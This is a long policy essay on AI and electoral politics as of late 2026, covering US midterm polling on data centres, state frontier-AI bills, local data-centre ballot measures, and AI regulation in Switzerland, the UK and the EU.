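The biggest difference is whether voters are asked to choose one issue or to rate each issue separately. In NBC's exit poll, 90 per cent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 per cent the cost of living, 74 per cent the war in Iran, 73 per cent immigration enforcement and 56 per cent AI and data centres. These shares add up to 382 per cent, so the average voter gave a high rating to nearly four of the five issues. A voter can call data centres a major factor but still rank them fifth, and will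 name prices or corruption when asked to choose one issue.

TrueDot's split sample isolates a second cause, the format of the question. Pollsters asked a random half of respondents how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. They asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the "how much" question only to people who said yes. Because the halves were random, the gap between 57 and 33 per cent comes from this difference in format, as "none" feels like an odd reply to a question that begins with "how much".

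Polls also differ in whether they ask about AI or data centres, which are different issues to a voter worried about electricity bills. In the TrueDot survey, 23 per cent named higher bills as their main worry about data centres and 15 per cent named harms from AI. In Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to a local data centre rose by 12 points in four months while demand for more AI regulation barely changed, which suggests that the two attitudes can move separately.

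None of these questions measures whether a voter would have chosen someone else if the candidates had swapped positions, which is what a candidate needs to know. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that voters would have. Most self-identified Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. They may have rated data centres important without changing their vote.

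A small number of switchers can still matter, but only in very close races. If 1 per cent of all voters changed sides over AI, all in the same direction, the margin would shift by two points. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". About 2.5 per cent of voters would have had to switch to Brown over data centres to account for the whole margin, nearly as many as the 3 per cent who named them as their top issue nationally.

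### Did supporting AI cost Republicans their seats?

Newsweek used votes and public statements to score every member of Congress from 1 (an AI sceptic) to 5 (an AI "booster"). The morning after the election, it reported that members with the records most favourable to AI were the most likely to have lost. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then, 13 were boosters. In the Senate, Newsweek counted two boosters among five defeated Republicans, which is 40 per cent, although it gave the figure as 60.

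Party is another obvious explanation. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, and 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans, so boosters would have lost more often even if no voter had thought about AI. Suppose Congress had 200 Republicans, 160 of them boosters, and 200 Democrats, 20 of them boosters. Suppose also that anger about prices defeated one in ten Republicans, regardless of their views on AI, and no Democrats.

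| | Members | Defeated | Share defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters | 180 | 16 | 8.9% |
| Everyone else | 220 | 4 | 1.8% |

In this invented example, boosters lose almost five times as often, for reasons unrelated to AI. Prices are a realistic cause, because the Associated Press's *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) attributes the party's losses to inflation, based on its voter poll.

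The figure of 13 out of 15 covers only Republicans, which removes the difference between parties, but it still needs a comparison with the Republicans who won, which Newsweek did not give. If 80 per cent of all House Republicans were boosters, 13 or more of the 15 losers would be boosters about 40 per cent of the time by chance alone. If only 60 per cent were, this would happen about 3 per cent of the time, and the finding would be worth taking seriously. Defeated members also come mostly from competitive districts, where Republicans may differ from their colleagues in many ways. A better test would compare how boosters and other Republicans did in similar districts.

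The advertising evidence points the other way. Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, according to an analysis that Christian Britschgi discusses in Reason. Britschgi suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue did less to distinguish Democrats. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to campaign on the issue. Neither the scorecard nor the advertising figures can establish how AI affected the vote.

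### What the new Congress might do

Hashim, who writes for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, agrees that AI did not decide most people's votes, but expects those votes to decide AI policy. With 56 Democratic senators, a bill would need four Republicans to reach 60, and Hashim thinks their defeat will make Republicans more willing to oppose Trump. Legislators also have less to fear from the industry's super PACs after South Carolina. Hashim expects the law that goes beyond the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it after losing badly. Polling by Cygnal gives his view some support. Asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, though hardly any had named AI as the reason for their vote.

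The same arithmetic also supports a sceptical reading. If Democrats finish with 54 senators, they need six Republicans to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoes the bill, 261 House Democrats would need 29 Republicans to override him, and 56 Senate Democrats would need 11. Members who won on prices and corruption will want to spend the first months of 2027 on those issues. Mills quotes Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic candidates, who was wary of treating local opposition to data centres as a national mandate.

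In Newsweek's scorecard, the average Democrat and the average Republican in Congress held similar positions on safety, regulation, national security and jobs. Party predicted a member's position only on data centres. Replacing Republicans with Democrats should therefore change policy on data centres more than policy on testing advanced models. The similarity could also help a safety bill, since a sponsor who needs four or six Republican senators could find them close to the Democratic position.

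A law's details will matter more than its title. Companies that have stopped fighting regulation in public can still try to influence which models it covers, who runs the tests and how many state laws it overrides, and few voters will follow that debate. An early law on electricity bills that left out testing would suggest that members of Congress were responding to the issue that decided votes in November. A law that required tests before release would be harder to explain that way, because almost nobody based their vote on testing.

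## American states and local ballots: what happens when voters decide one issue at a time

While Congress argued over whether to override state AI laws, California and New York adopted rules for the most advanced models. Many other states have nothing comparable. Nearly every state elects its legislators by majoritarian rules, so something other than the voting rule must explain the difference. In November 2026, local voters in ten states decided directly whether to restrict data centres.

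### Three bills and two governors

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

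OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other Democratic members of Congress from California. In August Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for advanced models and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes of this kind, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chambers passed the bill by about three to one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

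Poll results on SB 1047 depended on who wrote the question. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked Californians three times that summer and found between 59 and 70 per cent in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, warned respondents of large fines for start-ups and of companies leaving the state, and found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against.

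Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, to report serious incidents to the state and to protect employees who raise concerns. One draft also required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The state legislature passed a strict version in June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate, and supporters cited a poll in which 84 per cent of New Yorkers backed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

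| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Over $100 million to train a model | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
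| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress could still override both.

California had the same governor, the same party in control of both chambers and the same voting rule in 2024 and 2025. The main difference between the two years was how much the bill demanded. New York's legislators also wanted more than their governor would sign. In both states, the obstacle was a separately elected governor from the legislative majority's own party. Electing the legislature by proportional representation would not have removed the governor's veto.

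Legislators would have needed two thirds of each chamber, 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, to override Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The bill had received 29 votes in the Senate but had fallen a few short of 54 in the Assembly. California's legislature had not overridden a veto in more than 40 years.

One-party control probably made it easier to pass an AI law, but it did not determine what the law said. Republicans controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in Texas when it passed a 2025 law aimed at AI systems built for purposes such as encouraging self-harm. The law's sponsor had earlier dropped a much broader draft.

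The industry's local weight seems to explain why the two strict bills were softened better than it explains why the states acted at all. Newsom wrote in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. A governor there has more to lose if companies leave, but a California law also reaches most of the leading American developers where they work. A governor can also side against a legislature in a state without a large AI industry. Maine's governor vetoed a bill to pause data-centre construction until November 2027, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. On 3 November 2026, voters in Maine approved three local pauses of six months each.

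### Forty results out of forty-one

The Maine votes were among 41 local measures on data centres that Americans decided that day. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) found that the side wanting limits won 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of 940 people, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects. Another tracker, cited in The Van Wert Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026), counted 47 measures, and the side wanting limits won all but one of the 45 with results.

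| What the measure would do | Number | Voters' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ban data centres, fully or with exceptions | 17 | Approved |
| Pause construction for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Add zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Advise officials that residents are opposed | 2 | Approved |
| Advise officials that residents are in favour | 7 | Rejected |
| Allow or advance a project or site | 6 | Rejected |
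| Add a review of industrial projects (Harwood) | 1 | Rejected |

Opponents of data centres won 27 times when they needed a "yes" vote and 13 times when they needed a "no", so agreement bias could not have produced both results.

Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, passed a binding measure that requires a referendum before the city approves any development worth more than $450 million on the site of a former General Motors plant. A developer had proposed an $8 billion data centre there, but the rule would apply equally to a car factory. Residents needed 3,915 signatures to force a vote, and the city clerk certified 3,927, according to Ballotpedia News. The data-centre project had already collapsed by election day, but the measure still passed with 62.8 per cent, as Schulz (2026) reports in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*. Business groups objected that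 the rule would drive investors away from a site that needs $30 million of environmental clean-up.

The city council of Boulder City, Nevada, used a ballot measure, Question 1, to ask voters whether to allow data centres on about 14,000 acres of city-owned land, where the city already leases plots for solar power. Supporters wanted new revenue as the solar leases expire, and opponents worried about water and electricity. Nearly 71 per cent voted no (Heath, 2026, *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?*), in a city where registered Republicans outnumber Democrats by more than two to one.

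In June 2026 Smartland Energy proposed a gas power plant in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, that would sell electricity to a data centre on the next plot. Residents gathered signatures for a ban, and nearly 77 per cent of voters approved the ban five months after the proposal. Angela Huffman, a farmer who helped organise the petition, told the Ohio Capital Journal that people already knew about the issue and that the hard part was reaching them in time.

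Olson's free-rider problem is smaller in a town like Upper Sandusky, which has fewer than 7,000 residents. Each signature counts for far more there than in a national campaign, and each resident expects to live with the result. Ballot measures also need only a short period of unpaid work, whereas lobbying a legislature takes years.

The industry had money to respond. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, had about $50 million and planned to spend millions on advertising, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Opponents of data centres won all 25 contests in those three states. But the campaign was about data centres in general, so these results don't show how heavy spending against a single local petition could affect the vote.

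Such spending can also influence state ballots. In California in 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which let them keep treating their drivers as contractors, and about 59 per cent of voters approved it. A statewide measure on testing AI models would give AI companies a similar reason to spend.

### Separating one issue from the rest

Boulder City's voters re-elected Mayor Joe Hardy, who had been open to a data centre, with about 77 per cent of the vote on the same day that 71 per cent of them rejected data centres. If everyone voted in both contests, at least 48 per cent of voters backed Hardy and rejected data centres. Someone who saw only the mayoral result might have concluded that the city wanted data centres or did not care.

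Hardy's challenger had taken no public position on data centres, so that contest gave opponents of the centres little choice. For the council, Adam Schultheis campaigned mainly against data centres and finished third in a race for two seats, behind both incumbents. The ballot question may have hurt Schultheis, because residents who could stop the project directly no longer needed a councillor to do it. Voters in a town without such a question might punish their council more.

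Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres by two to one and also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta data centre the year before. A *recall* is a vote on whether to remove an official before the term ends. Like a ballot measure, it can let voters judge a single decision, because they do not have to choose a rival at the same time.

Party loyalty also matters less when a ballot question doesn't involve a candidate. Mills quotes Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, who saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in how these places voted. Heath notes that about two thirds of voters in Conneaut, Ohio, backed limits on data centres while splitting between the two candidates for governor. A Republican who opposes data centres can vote for a local ban without having to vote for a Democrat.

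Studies of other policies suggest that this has lasting effects. Matsusaka (2010) compared majority opinion with state law on ten issues and found that they matched 59 per cent of the time. A match was about 18 percentage points more likely in states where citizens can propose laws by petition. Those states may differ in other ways, but the gap is much larger than any effect of the voting rule that Rasmussen and colleagues could detect in Europe.

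Elected officials can also respond without a ballot. Ohio had 125 local data-centre moratoriums before the November vote (Rogelberg 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Voters nationwide had decided only six data-centre measures earlier in the year, so officials must have adopted nearly all of the 125. Where enough residents pay attention, a council elected by majoritarian rules may act before anyone collects signatures.

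### Officials and courts can still block a vote

A ballot measure removes the legislature's final say, but opponents can often try to stop the vote from taking place. In Trenton, Ohio, the council rejected a petition for limits on data centres, and WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026) reports that supporters prepared to take the matter to the state's Supreme Court. The measure still reached the ballot and passed by 80 to 20 per cent, limiting new data centres to 25 megawatts (Knobel, 2026, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*). Its effect on a 250-megawatt centre already under construction was unclear.

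Ashville, another Ohio community, adopted its agreement with a data-centre company as emergency legislation, and its fiscal officer refused to certify a petition against it. Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* explains that the Supreme Court ordered the officer to send the petition to the county board of elections. Voters then rejected the agreement.

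Other petitions failed. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that tax incentives for a data centre were not open to a referendum. In Joplin, also in Missouri, petitioners collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against a data centre ordinance they considered too weak, and the council repealed it, which cancelled the vote but also removed the rules. The 40 victories therefore leave out places where opponents lost before election day.

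### What the votes reveal about AI

Places that hold these votes usually have a proposed project nearby and residents willing to campaign against it. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen petitions and that the combined vote against data centres was 77 per cent. The difference in opinion between these places and the country as a whole looks small, although such places would be expected to be more hostile. About three quarters of voters nationally told NBC News on election day that they opposed a data centre in their own community (Mansoor, 2026, *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*). In Nevada the figure was 69 per cent, close to the 71 per cent who voted no in Boulder City. The main difference seems to be that residents of the ballot towns were following the issue more closely.

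The 41 results also contain less information than one might expect from so many votes. Nine of the measures were advisory, and four were votes on neighbouring parcels for the same project in Wilmington, Ohio. The measures' wording also differs too much for the results to be combined into a single public opinion. For example, someone who wanted a data centre in Janesville could still have voted to give residents the final say on it.

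Local votes can also produce a national result that few people would choose. A town with a data centre bears the noise and the demand for water and power, while people everywhere use the services. If 60 per cent of Americans wanted the country to build more data centres, but 75 per cent of every town's residents wanted them built somewhere else, every town would vote no and the country would build none.

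Even a clear majority against data centres is weak evidence of what voters want on AI safety. Huffman said she did not oppose AI or development in general, but objected to how the industry operated. Residents can see a building site but not a dangerous flaw in a model. A town could do little about such a flaw anyway, because a developer can train the model elsewhere. None of the 41 measures concerned testing models before release.

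Californians can put a proposed law to a statewide vote, but the petition needs more than half a million signatures, which usually means paying people to collect them. A group would have to raise millions of dollars for a cause that few people rank among their main concerns, and then face the companies' advertising. New York does not allow citizens to propose laws by petition, so the RAISE Act's supporters could not bypass their governor.

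### Switzerland: proportional elections and national referendums

Switzerland elects the larger chamber of its parliament by proportional representation and lets citizens overrule parliament. Citizens can force a national vote on a new law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, or on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 within 18 months. Switzerland has no general AI law. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to adapt existing laws sector by sector, with a draft due by the end of 2026. Switzerland's combination of proportional elections and referendums has therefore not produced early or broad AI rules.

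In 2021, 64 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a plan, approved by parliament, to let private companies issue electronic identity cards. Parliament then made the state the issuer, and 50.4 per cent accepted the new version in 2025. The proportionally elected parliament had given companies a role that most voters did not want them to have, and the referendum corrected this, though it took four years.

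Swiss voters also rejected a climate law in June 2021, with 51.6 per cent against, although the government and most of the large parties supported it. Its opponents had campaigned on the higher cost of petrol, heating and flights. Finnegan argues that governments in proportional systems can impose such costs because they have less to fear from angry voters, but a referendum lets those voters block the law themselves. Voters could reject compulsory AI testing in the same way if opponents persuaded them that it would delay everyday products or make them more expensive.

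## The United Kingdom: a manifesto promise of binding AI rules

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons faces few of the obstacles that stopped or softened AI bills in California and New York. No governor or president can veto its laws. The unelected House of Lords can delay most bills, but by convention it does not block one that carries out a manifesto promise. Britain is therefore a good test of the argument that voters can hold a single-party government to its promises.

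Labour's manifesto for the 2024 general election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). Labour won 63 per cent of the seats (411 of 650) with 33.7 per cent of the vote. By early December 2026 it had introduced no bill to regulate those companies, and the business secretary had argued on the BBC against introducing one.

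### How the promise faded

In July 2024 the new government set out its plans in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads to Parliament. The government said it intended to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models, but the accompanying list of bills included none on AI. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a bill within a year that would turn AI companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties.

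In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, launched a plan to spread AI through the economy and said that Britain would "test and understand" AI before regulating it. The next month Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas but had delayed it until at least the summer, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June it reported another delay of at least a year, so that one larger bill could also settle a dispute over AI companies' use of copyrighted work. In December 2025 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" and preferred to look for specific areas that needed rules.

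The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 carried over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to *Cyber security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The bill concerns the security of essential services such as hospitals and water companies. By the autumn, Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer without a general election and given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. Meanwhile, AI agents from American companies had attacked government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada, which increased the pressure to legislate (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

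Ministers sent mixed signals over the next three months. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in early September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the "full range of potential interventions" was still under consideration. At Labour's conference soon afterwards, Narayan declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

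A week later the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article against the change, explains how it could reach AI developers through their customers. If an energy company relied on an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more mildly, as a way for the government to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Much depends on detailed regulations that ministers would write later, after consulting industry.

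The amendment shows how quickly a single-party government can act. Smith complains that ministers introduced it at the last substantive stage, leaving about one day for debate. The amendment is also the nearest the government has come to binding rules on AI developers, although it covers risks to essential services but not, for example, the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

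On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to slow or regulate the most advanced AI and said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). This came close to refusing the manifesto promise outright, although Labour has until 2029 to change its mind.

### What British people want

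The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2024 that 72 per cent of people would be more comfortable with AI if it were governed by laws and regulation, ten percentage points more than in its 2022–23 survey. In late 2025 it asked 1,928 UK adults about regulation in more detail. The table compares some of their answers with the regulatory position a year later, drawing on *Guardrails for growth* (2026). That report, by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the British framework.

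| What the institute asked about | Support | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI products off the market until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down | 89% | No duty to provide evidence of safety before release |
| Power for government or regulators to halt harmful tools | 89% | The committee found that powers to restrict or halt deployment were lacking |
| Independent regulation of AI | 89% call it important | The AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator |
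| Mandatory safety testing | 82% | Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test before release |

The institute favours regulation, and agreement bias may have raised the figure for the first statement. But only 38 per cent of the same people thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI if that meant lighter rules. At least 51 per cent of the sample must therefore have agreed with the first statement but not the second, so agreement bias cannot explain the majority for safety. British respondents also preferred safety to innovation more strongly than those in any other country in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment.

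People accepted in these questions that safety checks might "slow things down", but they were not asked about the drawback that ministers now stress, that American companies might withhold their best models from Britain. In the closest question, fewer than a quarter disagreed that the government should prioritise British AI companies even if that meant forgoing more powerful foreign products. Parker does not say how many agreed and how many had no firm view, so this is only weak evidence that people would accept the loss.

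### The government's case for waiting

Ministers argue that a British law would have little to regulate, since the leading developers are American and Chinese. Narayan pointed out that companies release increasingly capable models openly, so no country can isolate itself. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). The government prefers to seek a global code when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

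Reynolds's main worry was losing access to the most advanced models. Officials also fear that a new regulator could make the AI Security Institute lose its early access to American systems, according to The Guardian, cited by Constantin. That access seems to need constant negotiation. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament, Narayan said that ministers had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" for the institute before models are released.

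Smith cites figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, that suggest how large the loss might be. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union. Even if EU regulation explains the whole difference, it affected only about four releases in every hundred. The loss could be greater if those four include the most capable models, or if companies are more willing to skip a market of 69 million people than one of 450 million. Still, the European figures give little reason to expect most models to disappear from Britain. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in the country.

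Some of the government's other arguments are weaker. Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes training a leading model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese cites, said this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without permission, but that is not a ban on training. British limits on training also would not protect people in Britain from a model trained in California.

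Narayan also compared AI with the early factories, where laws to protect child workers achieved little until Parliament created four inspectors to enforce them in 1833. The comparison supports spending on expert staff, and the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists. But unlike the factory inspectors, who could enter a mill and enforce a statute, the institute has to rely on companies' cooperation. The business committee warns that this does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told companies that cannot control the risks "do not release the system", but this was not legally binding.

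### Why Labour could drop the promise

Ministers had little reason to fear that breaking the promise would lose them many votes. Ipsos asks people each month to name the most important issues facing Britain. For most of 2025, the leading concerns in this survey, the Issues Index, were immigration, the economy and the health service, and AI did not make the top ten. As McGann and colleagues' British results suggested, few people were likely to change their vote over AI rules alone.

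The government's record on other technology issues also suggests that salience matters. In the October speech Narayan took credit for banning the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, for announcing a social media ban for under-16s, and for standing up to "the richest man in the world", Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok had produced such images. Ministers were willing to confront a powerful American company owner over a visible harm that made headlines, but they have been much more cautious about testing advanced models, an issue few people follow.

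American influence explains the timing better. Ministers were still promising a bill in November 2024, and the first reported delay came a month after Donald Trump returned to office. Britain wanted American investment and good relations with Washington, and in September 2025 the two governments signed a technology agreement alongside about £31 billion of promised investment from American companies. Investment was at stake throughout 2025, and in 2026 the government's main public argument became the fear of losing access to models. Both reasons come from Britain's dependence on American companies rather than its voting rule.

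The evidence on industry lobbying is harder to interpret. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the plan that Starmer launched in January 2025, and the government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that year. Parker reports that 84 per cent of people worried about government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. But close contact does not prove capture, and ministers who simply did what the companies wanted would probably not have tabled the October amendment. The companies' strongest influence may come from ministers' desire to examine new models before anyone else.

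The Conservatives, the main opposition party, did little to make Labour suffer politically for breaking its promise. They had decided in 2023 to rely on existing regulators instead of a new AI law, so they were poorly placed to attack Labour for doing the same. Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a bill in March 2025 to create an AI authority, but bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's help. PauseAI UK (2026), a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, got more than 60 politicians from several parties to sign a letter about companies' voluntary safety commitments.

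Much of the pressure came from parliamentary committees, on which Labour members are the largest group. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee objected that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that large developers can pass legal liability on to the smaller organisations that use their systems. The business committee, which has seven Labour MPs among its eleven members, opened its inquiry on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety. It then put their evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its November report recommended legislation and a duty on developers to prevent harm.

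Reynolds could reject compulsory testing less than three weeks later because the government controls most of the Commons' legislative time. Committees can publish recommendations but cannot make ministers introduce a bill. Labour could have used its majority to keep its promise at any point since 2024, but that majority also protected ministers from the MPs who wanted them to keep it. This fits Wlezien and Soroka's finding that governments that dominate their legislatures respond less to public opinion.

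### What a coalition partner might have changed

If the parties had won seats in exact proportion to their 2024 votes, Labour would have had about 219, the Liberal Democrats 79 and the Greens 42. Labour and the Liberal Democrats would have fallen short of the 326 needed for a majority, but with the Greens they would have had 340. This is conjecture, since people might have voted differently under another system.

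The Liberal Democrats and Greens had both called for AI regulation in their manifestos. They could have insisted that a coalition agreement set a date for a bill, and threatened to leave when ministers postponed it. A technology minister from either party might also have drafted the bill in 2024, before the change of US president.

The Liberal Democrats and Greens might equally have traded away binding AI rules. The Liberal Democrats cared more about social care and the Greens about climate policy, and few supporters of either party would have wanted them to bring down a government over AI testing. In 2010, Liberal Democrat candidates pledged to vote against any rise in university tuition fees, then joined a Conservative-led coalition that almost tripled the maximum fee. Voters punished the party, which fell from 57 seats to 8 in 2015, but tuition fees mattered far more to its supporters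 than AI rules did to voters in 2024. A coalition would also have depended on the same American companies for access to their models.

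## The European Union's AI Act: broad rules passed, then delayed

Most national governments in the European Union (EU) are coalitions, as Britain's might have been after 2024, and voters in every member state elect the European Parliament by proportional representation. In 2024 the EU adopted the world's first comprehensive AI law. This looks like the strongest evidence that proportional rules bring AI policy closer to the public, though the same institutions postponed much of the law two years later. The postponement took effect six days before the first of the affected rules would have applied.

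### Who decides, and what the Act requires

Only the European Commission can normally propose EU laws. National governments nominate its 27 members and the Parliament approves them as a group, so voters never elect a commissioner. The Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote, must then agree on a text. A bill in the Council usually needs the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The largest party group in the Parliament won 188 of the 720 seats in 2024, so every majority needs several groups.

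The AI Act bans a few practices, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, and regulates "high-risk" uses. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software for scoring exams, sorting job applications and judging who can get a loan. Before selling such a system, a developer must assess and reduce its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, allow human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure. Companies can show that they comply by following official European technical standards.

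A separate chapter covers *general-purpose models*, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must document how they built a model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and can face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. This comes close to the compulsory testing that most British and American respondents wanted, although the developers run the tests themselves and do not need approval before release.

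### The Parliament adds, three governments resist

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, the Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations. By then ChatGPT had made such models famous. In June 2023 the Parliament voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a version that put duties on developers of "foundation models". This version also required organisations using high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and banned live facial recognition in public places.

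That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without penalties. The three countries have about 47 per cent of the EU's population, so the other 24 could not have reached the 65 per cent needed to pass a law. But blocking a law takes at least four states, so the three needed one ally, of any size. The Parliament's negotiators refused to drop the subject, and in December they and the member states agreed on duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful.

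The three governments came to power under different voting systems. France's is majoritarian, Germany's is proportional, and Italy's is mixed, with most seats filled from party lists. Germany had a three-party coalition, and a Green minister ran one of the two ministries responsible for AI policy. Having a small party in charge of a relevant ministry might have helped in Britain, but it did not lead Germany to support strict rules.

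Domestic industry explains the French and German positions better. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, then among Europe's best-known developers of language models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. Italy had no company of similar prominence, so its motive is less clear.

### What Europeans told pollsters

Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, found in 2017 that 88 per cent of people thought robots and AI required careful management. The European Commission (2025) reported 84 per cent, although its question was about the workplace and mentioned privacy and transparency. More than 60 per cent in the newer survey viewed robots and AI at work positively, so people wanted rules without being hostile to the technology.

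A 2026 Eurobarometer question was better designed. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* reports that 80 per cent of Europeans wanted AI carefully regulated for safety "even if this means that AI developers face some constraints", while 15 per cent wanted as few restrictions as possible, even at some risk to safety. The two figures add up to 95 per cent (98 per cent in Belgium), which suggests that respondents had to choose a side. If so, agreement bias cannot explain the majority. However, the only drawback of regulation that the question mentioned was constraints on developers, not higher prices or later products.

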